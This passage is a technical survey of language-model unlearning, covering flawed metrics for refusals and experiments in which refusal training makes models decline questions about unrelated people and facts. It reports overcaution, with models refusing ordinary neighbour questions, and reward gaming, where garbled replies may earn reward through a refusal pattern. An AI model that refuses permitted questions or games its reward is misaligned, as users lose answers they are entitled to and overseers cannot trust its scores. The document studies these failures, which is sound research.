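Benchmarks that reward low word overlap with the old answer usually measure that overlap with ROUGE-L. Its recall variant is the length of the longest series of words that appear in the same order in the reply and the old answer, allowing gaps, divided by the number of words in the old answer.

*Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this goes wrong. The question is who wrote the Harry Potter series, and the old answer is "The author of the Harry Potter series is J.K. Rowling". That answer has ten words, counting "J.K." as one. The first two replies in the table come from the paper, and the two refusals are additions to its example.

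| Reply | Reveals the answer? | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|
| "J.K. Rowling is their author." | Yes | 0.2 |
| "The author of the Harry Potter series is Jhon." | No | 0.8 |
| "I don't know." | No | 0 |
| "I'm not sure who the author of the Harry Potter series is." | No | 0.8 |

"I don't know" gets a perfect score because it shares no words with the old answer. The reply that reveals Rowling comes second. The longer refusal repeats the words of the question, so it scores as badly as the reply that invents an author. A developer who picks models by this score will therefore tend to prefer curt refusals to polite refusals and plausible guesses. Yoon and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which benchmarks count missing answers, so methods designed to block answers look like the best unlearning methods.

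A forget score also covers only the forget set, so it doesn't measure how far the forgetting extends. For *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) generated a second set of texts for each forget set, with related content but different wording. They unlearned three models on three datasets with NPO or RMU, then compared the two sets on seven common measures of forgetting. In 61.1% of cases, the two sets' averages differed by more than half a standard deviation, and the related text usually seemed less forgotten. For example, a model could appear to have forgotten a novel while its scores on fan fiction based on that novel had barely changed.

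These results are some evidence against the strong claim that unlearning tends to spread across a whole subject. The evidence is limited because neither method trains the model to refuse, and the measures mostly test how well the model predicts or reproduces text. A model could predict fan fiction as well as before and still refuse to discuss it.

As the toy case showed, refusing a few neighbour questions barely changes a model's score on a general exam. Refusing five of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU would lower the score by at most 0.04 percentage points. The score might not fall at all, because common evaluation software never lets the model refuse. The software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the most probable letter as its answer, even if the model would say "I don't know" in conversation.

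Safety training provides some direct evidence that general benchmark scores and refusals can change independently. To reduce false refusals, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) changed how the replies in safety-training data expressed refusals. Scores on six general benchmarks, including MMLU and tests of arithmetic and physical common sense, hardly changed.

A general exam can still reveal refusals on the subjects it covers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that Claude Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the testing company Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The model's score on the company's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A developer who removes hazardous biology could therefore catch broad refusals with a science exam, as long as the model has to write out its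 answers and the developer looks at that exam's score separately. This is harder when the removed topic is a novelist or a single historical event, because exams rarely have enough questions on closely related subjects.

### Detecting a refusal

Even with the right questions, a benchmark needs a way to identify refusals. The simplest method searches for stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "as an AI". Röttger and colleagues found that it misclassified GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal, because the reply began with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". Jordan found that phrase matching can overcount or undercount refusals. It gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% according to the judges, because that model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Opus 5 refuses in more conversational language, so phrase matching gave it a rate of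 7.0%, compared with 11.5% according to the judges.

When refusals are counted by matching phrases, the count depends heavily on which phrases are on the list. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026), which tests unlearning in models that handle images and text, counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase on a list that includes "harmful", "illegal" and "dangerous". A correct answer to a question about asbestos would probably count as a refusal because it would contain one of these words.

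*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) uses a list of refusal expressions better suited to unlearning, such as "I don't know", "unclear" and "unable to answer". The paper checked the list against GPT-4.1-mini's labels for 4,000 replies from models that had gone through four unlearning methods. The list caught 90.6% of the replies labeled as refusals and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others.

Even low error rates like these matter when refusals are rare. Suppose a model refuses 2% of neighbour questions and the detector makes errors at the same rates. The detector would report a refusal rate of about 4%, and more than half of the replies it flagged would not be refusals. If the same model refused 90% of the forget questions, the detector would report about 82%. Together, these errors would make the model look less selective than it is. Real refusal rates on neighbour questions can be this low (3.4% in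 *Unlearning That Lasts*), so small differences between methods may come from the detector.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measures refusal by adding up the probabilities that the model gives to a fixed list of refusal phrases after each question, rather than by reading its replies. This can show that a model has moved closer to refusing even if it still answers. But the measure doesn't count refusals worded differently, and the list includes "No,", which is also a normal way to begin answering a yes-or-no question.

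Trained classifiers depend less on exact wording than phrase matching does, but some detect unsafe text rather than refusals. LlamaGuard-3 labels text as safe or unsafe. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that a needless refusal is safe text, so the classifier labels it correctly and misses the over-refusal. In a check on fine-tuned Gemma models, LlamaGuard-3 usually found less over-refusal than phrase matching did. A classifier with a separate label for refusals, such as WildGuard, is a better choice.

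The remaining option is to give a language model written definitions of several labels and have it judge each reply. When Röttger and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, its labels ranked the models in the same order as the human annotators' labels but missed most of the partial refusals. For Llama 2 with its original instructions, GPT-4 labelled 5.6% of replies to safe questions as partial refusals, compared with 21.6% for the human annotators. Newer judges may do better. Jordan labelled 100 replies without seeing the labels from two newer judges, and Jordan's labels matched theirs in 91% of the cases where the two judges agreed.

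### Avoidance and matched questions

Topic avoidance is the hardest kind of reply to detect. A model asked who plays Jack Torrance in *The Shining* might reply that the film is famous for its hotel setting and unsettling music. The reply contains no refusal phrase, a safety classifier would pass it, and ROUGE would count it as perfect forgetting if the actor were the target. Human annotators could also disagree about it, because the XSTest rules treat a reply that only offers an alternative as a full refusal, but a direct attempt to answer as compliance even if it is irrelevant. To classify such a reply, a judge needs to know the correct answer, check whether the reply gives it, and, if not, decide whether the reply is an evasion or a wrong answer.

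In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models for help with protein design and sorted the replies into compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-response. Indirect refusal is a separate label for avoidance, where the model deflects the request or answers a modified version of it. Only 1.1% of replies got that label, compared with 29.1% for direct refusal.

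The three judge models gave three different labels to 2% of the replies, and these ties were settled by taking the most restrictive label. Only two of the five possible labels are forms of compliance, so any three different labels must include a refusal or a non-response. Weidener and colleagues argue that in nearly all these cases the judges disagreed only about the type of refusal, since the final label was a refusal or a non-response. But because of the tie-breaking rule, the final labels are not evidence that the judges agreed on whether the model had refused. This affects few replies in *RefusalBench*, but the problem would be larger for an unlearned model that often avoids questions.

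*RefusalBench* is more useful as an example of how to choose questions. Its 141 prompts come in 47 groups of three, and each group poses the same task for an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated organisms. *RefusalBench* subtracts the refusal rate on the first kind from the rate on the third. The result, called Youden's J, is 1 for a model that refuses every task of the third kind and none of the first, and 0 for a model that refuses both kinds equally often. Total refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%, but they were a poor guide to selectivity. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked only seventh by total refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions.

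The same calculation would work for unlearning. A model that refuses 95% of the questions about King and 90% of matched questions about other novelists has a J of 0.05. One that refuses 80% and 5% has a J of 0.75, although it answers more of the questions about King. Replacing "Stephen King" with "J.K. Rowling", as Zhang, Jin and colleagues did, is an easy way to produce matched questions. The developer should keep only the matched questions that the original model answered correctly, since a refusal is no loss if the model never knew the answer.

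J measures selectivity only in models that forget by refusing. A model trained with NPO might invent answers about King and answer everything else correctly, but its J would be close to zero because it refuses nothing. A developer comparing such a model with one trained to say "I don't know" also needs to know how many questions about King, and how many about other topics, each model answers correctly.

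## Models trained on "I don't know" answers

The clearest case of broad refusal after unlearning comes from an experiment by Yuan and colleagues. They tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, forget 20 real people it knew well, such as the film director Dario Argento, using 20 questions about each. For the forget loss, they trained the model to answer these questions with refusals from their list of 100. For the retain loss, they used the ordinary training loss on questions about 20 other people. They then tested the model on another 20 people who were in neither set.

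The retain set therefore contained plenty of neighbour questions, but unlearning still harmed the model's answers about neighbours. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and the last column is for a different retain loss, explained below. Neighbour utility is the harmonic mean of six measurements, including the three in the bottom rows.

| Measurement | Before unlearning | "I don't know" training, ordinary retain loss | "I don't know" training, answer-preservation loss |
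|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6384 | 0.6248 | 0.6204 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.7551 | 0.7453 | 0.7324 |
| TriviaQA | 0.5108 | 0.2477 | 0.3360 |
| Forgetting score | 0.3040 | 0.8210 | 0.8244 |
| Neighbour utility | 0.6145 | 0.0000 | 0.5311 |
| Neighbours: word overlap with the right answer | 0.7803 | 0.0015 | 0.7076 |
| Neighbours: probability of the right answer | 0.3375 | 0.3550 | 0.3000 |
| Neighbours: share of replies that imply the right answer | 0.6275 | 0.0000 | 0.4375 |

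With the ordinary retain loss, the MMLU score fell by little more than one percentage point, while neighbour utility fell to zero. Neighbour utility is zero if any one of its six measurements is zero, so that figure alone could exaggerate the damage. But word overlap was also close to zero, and Yuan and colleagues describe the replies as mostly refusal templates. The model could still write out solutions to arithmetic problems, so the refusals had not spread everywhere. Its TriviaQA score halved, so a developer who checked that test separately would have seen a sign of the problem.

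Even this warning mostly disappeared when Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Neighbour utility was again zero, but the TriviaQA score was 0.4628 and the MMLU score was slightly higher than before unlearning. The model averaged 0.5568 over five general benchmarks, the best of the nine unlearning methods compared. A developer choosing by that average would have picked a model that refused nearly every question about people it was supposed to remember.

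### Why the retain loss did not prevent it

Yuan and colleagues argue that the ordinary retain loss is poorly suited to "I don't know" training. It keeps the right answer probable, which is what a developer needs when the forget loss makes answers less probable. "I don't know" training instead makes refusals more probable, and the ordinary retain loss has no term that specifically counteracts this. The neighbour results fit this account, because the probability of the right answer rose slightly even as that answer disappeared from the replies.

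A model can keep an answer probable and still never give it because of how researchers measure the probability. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To score an answer, researchers supply its earlier tokens and check how much probability the model gives to the next one, then average over the whole answer. This average can be high even if the model would never start the answer, as long as it would be likely to continue the answer once started.

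Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the right answer has 20 tokens. The model gives the first one a probability of 0.3 and each of the other 19 a probability of 0.95, so the average is

(0.3 + 19 × 0.95) / 20 ≈ 0.92.

Suppose the first token of a refusal is the most probable one, with a probability of 0.4. A model that always writes the most probable token will start the refusal and finish it. It never reaches the 19 well-preserved tokens, so the user gets a refusal every time.

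The retain loss on this answer is −log(0.3) − 19 log(0.95), or about 2.2. If the first token had also kept a probability of 0.95, the loss would be about 1.0. Training software commonly averages the loss over the tokens, which reduces the difference to about 0.06. The minimum loss of 4.6 calculated earlier for a refused neighbour question assumed that the model gave refusals a total probability of 0.99. But a model that always writes its most probable token can refuse every time with a much lower loss, because the first token of the refusal only has to be slightly more probable than the first token of the answer.

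The gap is smaller when Yuan and colleagues use the same training on TOFU. A model trained to forget two of the invented authors assigned an average probability of 0.94 to the right answers about the others, but the average word overlap between its replies and those answers was only 0.47. That average could come from a mixture of good answers and refusals or from many mediocre answers, so it is weaker evidence than the near-zero overlap in the experiment on real people.

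Yuan and colleagues also tried the alternative retain loss, which keeps the model's probabilities close to the original model's using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This loss covers every possible next token, so it does penalise a rise in the probability of a refusal's first token. But when they combined it with DPO, which also trains on refusals, neighbour utility was still zero. A missing penalty on refusals therefore can't be the whole explanation. The penalty also has to be strong enough to outweigh the forget loss, and one bad token in a long answer may add too little to the retain loss.

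### A retain loss that pushes back

To fix this, Yuan and colleagues designed the answer-preservation loss, which compares the right answer y to a retain question x with a refusal r:

L_AP = (1/β) · E_R[log(1 + (p_θ(r | x) / p_θ(y | x))^β)]

The loss is small when the answer is much more probable than the refusal. Its gradient is

W · ∇[log p_θ(r | x) − log p_θ(y | x)], with W = 1 / (1 + (p_θ(y | x) / p_θ(r | x))^β).

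Each training step therefore makes the refusal less probable and the answer more probable, and the weight W sets how strongly. The loss has little effect on a question while the answer is much more probable than the refusal, and its effect grows as the refusal becomes more probable. With β = 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, W is about 0.09 when the answer is ten billion times more probable than the refusal, 0.5 when the two are equally probable, and about 0.91 when the refusal is ten billion times more probable.

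With this loss, neighbour utility on real people rose from zero to 0.5311, and the forgetting score stayed about the same. This tests the diagnosis fairly directly, since the forget loss was unchanged. The test is imperfect because the new loss both discourages refusals and changes how much each answer counts, and Yuan and colleagues did not test these two changes separately.

The same repair worked on TOFU, where the neighbour questions in the test came from the retain set. The next table shows the average probability of the right answer for the remaining invented authors, then the word overlap between the model's replies and the right answers on three groups of questions.

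| Authors to forget | Retain loss | Other invented authors, probability | Other invented authors, overlap | Real authors, overlap | World facts, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 2 | Answer preservation | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 10 | Ordinary | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | Answer preservation | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 20 | Ordinary | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
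| 20 | Answer preservation | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

When the model had to forget two authors, it also refused many questions about the other invented authors but still answered questions about world facts. When it had to forget ten, it stopped answering almost all questions, including ones like where the Eiffel Tower is. The size of the forget set may not be the only cause, because five passes through a larger set also mean more training steps.

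"I don't know" training doesn't always end this way. When Yuan and colleagues used LoRA on TOFU with the ordinary retain loss, the models trained to forget two or ten authors kept a utility of about 0.75 but forgot very little, with forgetting scores below 0.3. With 20 authors, the forgetting score reached 0.71 and utility fell to 0.43. With answer preservation, all three LoRA models scored between 0.67 and 0.75 on forgetting and kept a utility of about 0.75. Ordinary "I don't know" training seems to have a narrow range, if any, in which the model refuses what it should without refusing much else.

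Answer preservation became less effective under repeated forgetting requests. Yuan and colleagues removed 10% of TOFU's authors at a time, nine times in a row, each time using only the authors not yet forgotten as the retain set. Utility declined over the last few rounds and was close to zero by the end. The model still gave good answers about the remaining authors, so the loss protected the data it was applied to. The decline was on questions about real authors and world facts, which had never been in the retain set.

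They suspect that the shrinking retain set caused the decline. With few questions left, the model can easily make all their answers far more probable than a refusal, so W becomes small and training does little to prevent refusals on other questions. To test this, they added unrelated examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and replies, to keep the retain set from falling below 2,000 examples. This largely prevented the decline. Keeping general examples in the retain set, as well as neighbours, seems important for a developer who expects many deletion requests.

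### Finding where the refusals stop

The real people in the test by Yuan and colleagues were all neighbours of roughly the same kind, so the results can't show how refusals fade with distance from the target. Peleg and colleagues built a dataset called SUITE to measure this. Its Challenger data is the "fine" version in the earlier comparison of retain sets, and the dataset also covers the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship.

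For each topic, the researchers chose 25 facts to forget and asked about each in three ways. A direct question names the topic, such as how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. A reverse question starts from the answer, such as which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. An indirect question leaves out the name and refers only to the disaster of January 1986. The researchers also reworded each question 15 times, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model didn't reveal the answer in response to any question about it.

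This strictness matters because a model can learn to withhold facts only when a question includes the topic's name. After training on the coarse data, whose forget set had only direct questions, the NPO model revealed 16% of the facts in response to direct questions and 92% in response to reverse questions. The RMU model revealed 4% and 100%, respectively.

SUITE groups the knowledge to keep into up to 16 tiers of topics, at increasing distances from the topic to forget. The closest tier for Challenger covers facts about the shuttle apart from the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. The next tier covers the loss of the shuttle Columbia, and later tiers include Chernobyl and the Hubble telescope. The five most distant tiers never appear in training. Lexical probes use words from the topic in another sense, for example by asking about the depth of Challenger Deep. Syntactic probes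 copy the form of a question about the topic but change the subject, for example by asking how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres.

The table shows percent accuracy on these questions after training on the coarse data, which follows the design of the older dataset from *Unlearning That Lasts*. The coarse data's retain set covered only the five topics nearest to the disaster and left out the shuttle itself.

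| Model | General knowledge | Syntactic probes | Lexical probes | Other facts about the shuttle | Five nearest topics | More distant topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 36 | 70 | 44 | 36.0 | 47.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 64 | 6 | 42 | 0 | 13.6 | 18.8 |
| NPO | 85 | 26 | 58 | 16 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| PDU | 87 | 20 | 64 | 12 | 24.0 | 34.0 |
| RMU | 84 | 34 | 56 | 0 | 37.6 | 44.8 |
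| JensUn | 88 | 24 | 64 | 0 | 36.0 | 43.2 |
| JensUn++ | 87 | 36 | 70 | 0 | 32.0 | 43.2 |

Every method except gradient ascent preserved general knowledge, but four of the six models could no longer answer any questions about the shuttle. There were only 25 such questions, and the original model answered 11, so the percentages are rough. Still, a drop from 11 to none in four models is unlikely to be due to chance.

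The models that scored zero behaved very differently. Peleg and colleagues print five models' replies to the question about the shuttle's first flight. Only JensUn++ gave a proper refusal, saying that it was unable to verify the information. JensUn, trained on "No idea", kept repeating "No". The gradient ascent model produced a muddled sentence about 2011, NPO gave a wrong date, and PDU denied that a shuttle called Challenger had existed. The broad refusal shortcut explains the JensUn++ reply and perhaps the JensUn one, but the other failures need a different explanation.

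JensUn++ correctly answered "L" when asked for the first letter to repeat in the word "Challenger", and it gave no refusals or gibberish on any of the ten questions that used the word in an unrelated sense. Its refusals seem to have been triggered by the subject of the shuttle. JensUn reacted partly to the word itself. "No" appeared in six of its ten replies, but in only two when the researchers wrote "challenger" without the capital.

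### What better neighbour questions achieved

SUITE's training data, described earlier, adds questions about the shuttle to the retain set. After training on this data, JensUn++ answered 36% of the test questions about the shuttle, up from zero, and still revealed none of the facts it was meant to forget. The test questions differed from the training questions, so the model had learned something general about which questions to answer.

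Removing parts of the new training data made little difference. Average retain accuracy was 50.5% with all the data, 48.5% without the syntactic questions, 49.5% without the lexical questions and 50.0% without the general knowledge data. Peleg and colleagues suggest that the lexical questions matter little because the questions about the shuttle already contain the word "Challenger". Adding the shuttle questions probably produced most of the gain in retain accuracy, though none of these runs left them out.

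The closest tier remains the hardest to protect. The next table shows results from Peleg and colleagues, who used SUITE's training data to make three models forget all four topics at once. "Closest" is the percentage accuracy on the closest tier, and "revealed" is the percentage of facts meant to be forgotten that appeared in at least one reply.

| Method | Llama, closest | Llama, revealed | Ministral, closest | Ministral, revealed | Qwen, closest | Qwen, revealed |
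|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.0 | 95 | 38.7 | 88 | 40.0 | 89 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 32.0 | 38 | 10.7 | 36 | 29.3 | 53 |
| NPO | 29.3 | 35 | 26.7 | 62 | 30.7 | 43 |
| PDU | 42.7 | 62 | 26.7 | 64 | 30.7 | 38 |
| JensUn | 37.3 | 8 | 25.3 | 20 | 33.3 | 4 |
| JensUn++ | 36.0 | 8 | 22.7 | 0 | 33.3 | 10 |

On Llama and Qwen, the two methods that train on refusals made the models forget far more than the other three did, and mostly did less damage to the closest tier. The exception is PDU on Llama, but that model still revealed 62% of the facts. A good overall average can hide damage to the closest tier. On Ministral, the JensUn++ model revealed none of the facts and had the best overall retain accuracy of the five methods (51.3%, compared with 53.1% before unlearning), but its right answers on the 75 questions in the closest tier fell from 29 to 17.

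Some of these losses are still refusals. After training on SUITE, a Llama model unlearned with JensUn++ refused to name the friend who travelled to India with Steve Jobs in 1974 or say what covered the shuttle's nose cap, but it correctly named the lead single from one of Britney Spears's albums. Peleg and colleagues do not report a refusal rate for the closest tier, so we can't tell how much of the remaining damage comes from refusals rather than wrong answers.

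### How JensUn and JensUn++ stay selective

JensUn, introduced in *Unlearning That Lasts*, trains the model to say "No idea", so on the account by Yuan and colleagues it should be at risk of refusing everything. The main difference is in how it measures the distance from the target reply. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their midpoint M = ½(P + Q):

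JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

To see why this helps, let q be the probability that the model gives to the next token of the refusal. The size of the forget loss's gradient, taken with respect to the model's raw scores for the next token, is

- 2(1 − q) for the KL divergence, which here amounts to the ordinary "I don't know" loss;
- q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) for the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

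At the start of training, q is tiny. With q = 0.001, the gradient is about 2.0 for the KL divergence and 0.007 for Jensen–Shannon. The retain loss, which penalises differences from the original model, has zero gradient at first because the model hasn't changed yet. The first updates are therefore large and unopposed with the KL divergence, whereas with Jensen–Shannon the push towards refusal starts small, so the retain loss can begin to counteract it before it grows.

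On the older dataset, retain accuracy was 60.1% before unlearning, 56.0% after JensUn and 51.3% after the KL version. JensUn also kept the quality of general replies closer to the original model's. It scored 0.48 and the KL version scored 0.36, where 0.5 means equal quality.

The KL version is close to the ordinary training that made Llama refuse nearly every question about other people, yet here it lowered retain accuracy by less than nine points. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the balance of the data may matter. The older dataset has four retain questions in training for every forget question, whereas the sets of real people were equal in size. Topping up the retain set also worked in the repeated TOFU requests, which suggests that the balance matters, but neither paper isolates the effect of this ratio.

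JensUn++ changes JensUn in several ways. It uses a natural refusal as the target, adjusts the balance between the two losses during training, and pairs each retain question with a forget question of similar form. It also puts half the weight of each loss on the first token of the reply, because a model that starts wrongly never reaches the rest of the right answer, as in the 20-token illustration. Peleg and colleagues do not test the first-token weighting by itself, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

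They also tested teaching the model to break off and refuse partway through the old answer. Without this training, the model revealed 48% of the Challenger facts instead of none, even though its training loss was almost zero. Evidently, a model that learns to refuse only at the start of an answer can still reveal a lot of what it was meant to forget. Retain accuracy was almost the same with and without the change, so training the model to refuse more persistently did not make it refuse more broadly.

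### Evidence against a general tendency to refuse

The audit of JensUn's replies is the best direct evidence that refusal training can stay selective. Only 4.2% of its replies to neighbour questions were refusals or fragments of refusals. The method also works with "Don't know that" in place of "No idea", so it doesn't depend on one particular phrase to make a model forget.

The audit's questions came from the retain set, and some methods do much better on questions used in training than on new ones. After training on the coarse Challenger data, NPO's accuracy on the retain questions used in training rose from 27.7% to 76.5%, while its accuracy on new questions about the same topics fell from 36.0% to 20.8%. JensUn's accuracy on the new questions stayed at 36.0%, so the low refusal rate in the audit probably holds for new questions on topics that the retain set covers. Accuracy was zero on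 questions about the shuttle, which the retain set did not cover.

*Unlearning That Lasts* reports an intermediate result on RWKU. After JensUn was used to make a model forget ten famous people, accuracy on neighbour questions fell from 60.8% to 42.4%. The paper attributes the larger loss to the retain questions used in training, which were completely different from those in the test. DPO, which also trains on refusals, did worse, at 24.4%. Plain training on refusals kept accuracy at 59.2%, but only because it barely worked, with the model still revealing 74.8% of the answers it was meant to forget, down from 78.6%.

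Suppression-based methods also damage neighbours, but mostly without causing refusals. In the experiment on real people, NPO with the ordinary retain loss cut neighbour utility from 0.6145 to 0.2144. The replies still shared many words with the right answers (an overlap of 0.54), but only 13% implied the right answer, down from 63%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model tended to give relevant but incorrect answers. The model's TriviaQA score fell to zero, much lower than after "I don't know" training.

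In one example from TOFU, models were asked to name a romance author from Kingston, Jamaica, whom they should have remembered. The NPO model claimed that Kingston had no renowned romance authors. The model trained on refusals with the ordinary retain loss said it didn't know. With answer preservation, the refusal-trained model named the author correctly. The false claim is arguably worse than the refusal, because the user has no reason to doubt it.

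Methods without a refusal target don't always cause this damage either. Yuan and colleagues also trained the model to give every possible next token the same probability on forget questions. It produced gibberish about the people it had to forget, but its neighbour utility was 0.4901 and its TriviaQA score was 0.4851, close to the original. Low neighbour accuracy therefore can't be taken as a sign of refusal, and a model can score well on forgetting without refusing.

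Occasional examples suggest that suppression can trigger refusals the model had already learned. When Peleg and colleagues asked an NPO model about the doctor in the Salem witch trials, which it had been trained to forget, it refused on the grounds that it could not promote harmful or discriminatory behaviour. NPO training includes no example refusals, so this one presumably came from earlier safety training. This is a single printed example, and the same model gave confused or wrong answers to the printed questions about the launch pad and the Apple board member who advised Steve Jobs on his treatment.

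## Models trained by reinforcement learning

One refusal from an NPO model is weak evidence that training can cause refusals even when it includes no examples of them. Reinforcement learning allows a better test. The model writes its own replies, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. To make a model forget Stephen King, a developer needs only a way to score replies, called the *reward*. That reward can give a refusal the same score as any other reply that reveals nothing.

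### How GRPO works

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek developed to train models in mathematics. One training step works like this:

1. The model writes several replies to the same question, often eight. It chooses words partly at random, so the replies differ.
2. The reward function gives each reply a score, r.
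3. The algorithm computes each reply's *advantage*, A = (r − m) / (s + ε). Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
4. An update to the weights makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely.

A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for moving away from the starting model keep training stable.

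Suppose one of eight replies refuses and scores 1, while the other seven reveal the answer and score 0. The mean is 0.125, so the refusal gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If all eight reveal the answer, every score and every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from that question.

GRPO can therefore only strengthen replies that the model already gives sometimes. These replies make up the model's *policy support* ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training). If a model refuses 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight replies will contain a refusal. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez, 2026) reports this problem in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Nearly all the models' replies revealed the facts to be forgotten, and using groups of 16 and 32 did not help. The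 usual solution is a *warm-up*, a short round of supervised training on examples of the replies the developer wants.

How often the model already gives each kind of reply also matters when several kinds score equally well. Suppose the reward is 1 for any reply that reveals nothing about King, and the model currently refuses in 5% of its replies and invents an answer in 0.5%. A refusal and an invented answer in the same group get the same advantage, but refusals are ten times as common, so training strengthens them more. A model that invents answers more often than it refuses could end up inventing every answer under the same reward.

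### A separate reward for neighbour questions

In RULE, Zhang, Jin and colleagues begin with a warm-up on refusals that name the person, such as "I don't know the answer about Stephen King". They then apply reinforcement learning to a mixture of questions about King and *boundary questions*, the near-copies in which GPT-4o-mini has replaced King with someone else. The reward has one formula for each kind of question:

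- about King: r = ½ · I(the reply refuses) + ½ · I(the reply names King)
- boundary question: r = ½ · I(the reply does not refuse) + ½ · I(the reply overlaps enough with a reference answer)

where I(...) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.

This makes broad refusal a poor strategy. If the two kinds of question are equally common, a model that refuses everything and names the person each time averages about 0.5. A model that answers everything correctly averages 0.75, as long as its answers name King, and one that refuses selectively averages 1.

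The table shows results on RWKU for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including versions with parts of the method missing. The forget and retain scores measure word overlap, so the forget score should be low and the retain score high. The naturalness score measures the quality of the replies to questions about the target.

| Version | Forget score | Naturalness | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 70.6 | 87.6 |
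| Warm-up only | 57.1 | 73.4 | 77.4 |
| Full method with GRPO | 27.7 | 89.1 | 73.7 |
| No warm-up | 71.4 | 65.7 | 85.2 |
| Instruction to forget in place of the warm-up | 44.2 | 66.9 | 65.5 |
| Boundary questions replaced | 19.9 | 25.4 | 23.6 |

The model without a warm-up barely changed, as one would expect if it almost never refused. The full method forgot far more than the warm-up alone, and Zhang, Jin and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off as Pareto-optimal. But the retain score fell by about 14 points in total, ten of them from the warm-up. The researchers added the boundary questions because the warmed-up model refused too many similar questions, yet reinforcement learning lowered the retain score a little further, even as it made the model much better at withholding facts about the target. They do not count refusals among the neighbour questions, so the lost points could also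 come from wrong answers.

The method's effect on neighbours also varies between runs. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *What Should LLMs Forget* and got a similar retain score with GRPO (71.9). With PPO, the older algorithm GRPO is based on, they got 61.4, compared with 73.9 in the original paper.

### Was it universal refusal?

The model in the last row of the table probably wrote mostly broken text rather than refusals, although its results look like the broad refusal shortcut and Zhang, Jin and colleagues say that it collapsed into "universal refusal". The evidence is its naturalness score, for which a language model gave each reply 1 to 5 marks each for readability, helpfulness and truthfulness. The marking instructions give "I don't know" only 1 for helpfulness, but the reply is fluent and should get 5 for readability. Even with 1 for truthfulness, it would average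 2.3 out of 5, or 47%. The model scored 25.4%, close to the minimum of 20%. (This assumes that the percentages are marks divided by five, which fits the paper's other figures.) The appendix prints no replies from this version of the model that could confirm this.

The reward may have encouraged broken text because it detects refusals by searching for patterns from a long list. One pattern is just "Unfortunately" followed by a comma, so a garbled reply containing that and King's name could earn the full reward. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that the patterns agreed with human judgement on more than 95% of sampled replies, but that agreement may not hold for a model that has stopped writing normal sentences.

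For this version of the model, Zhang, Jin and colleagues replaced the boundary questions with questions about another person on RWKU's list of targets, but it is also unclear whether the reward favoured answering or refusing them. They call these questions "unrelated rejection targets" in one place and say in another that the model was supposed to retain the other person's information. If the reward favoured refusing these questions too, nothing in training encouraged the model to answer anything. The experiment is therefore good evidence that matched boundary questions protect a model's other knowledge, but poor evidence that models drift towards refusal without them.

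### Which neighbour questions are hardest to protect

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay What Matters*, noticed that RULE soon earned high rewards on some questions but kept failing on others. Their version, ReRULE, saves groups of replies with a low average reward and trains on them again later. On the Harry Potter books from MUSE, ReRULE raised the retain score from 46.3 to 56.2 without weakening forgetting. When they saved random groups instead, the score stayed at 46.3, so the gain came from choosing low-reward groups. But RULE's original paper reports a retain score of 55.6 on the same test, which makes the improvement less impressive. On RWKU, the retain score rose by only 0.4 points, and on TOFU, utility fell slightly.

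Pang and colleagues print three of the hard questions. The model should refuse to say what phrase Professor Umbridge made Harry write, or how long Snape had taught at Hogwarts, but it should name the dragon that Hagrid kept illegally. All three are about the plot of the same series, and they contain no cue for which ones to refuse. In RULE's experiments on famous people, the name in the question determines whether the model should refuse, which may be why replay helped so much less on RWKU.

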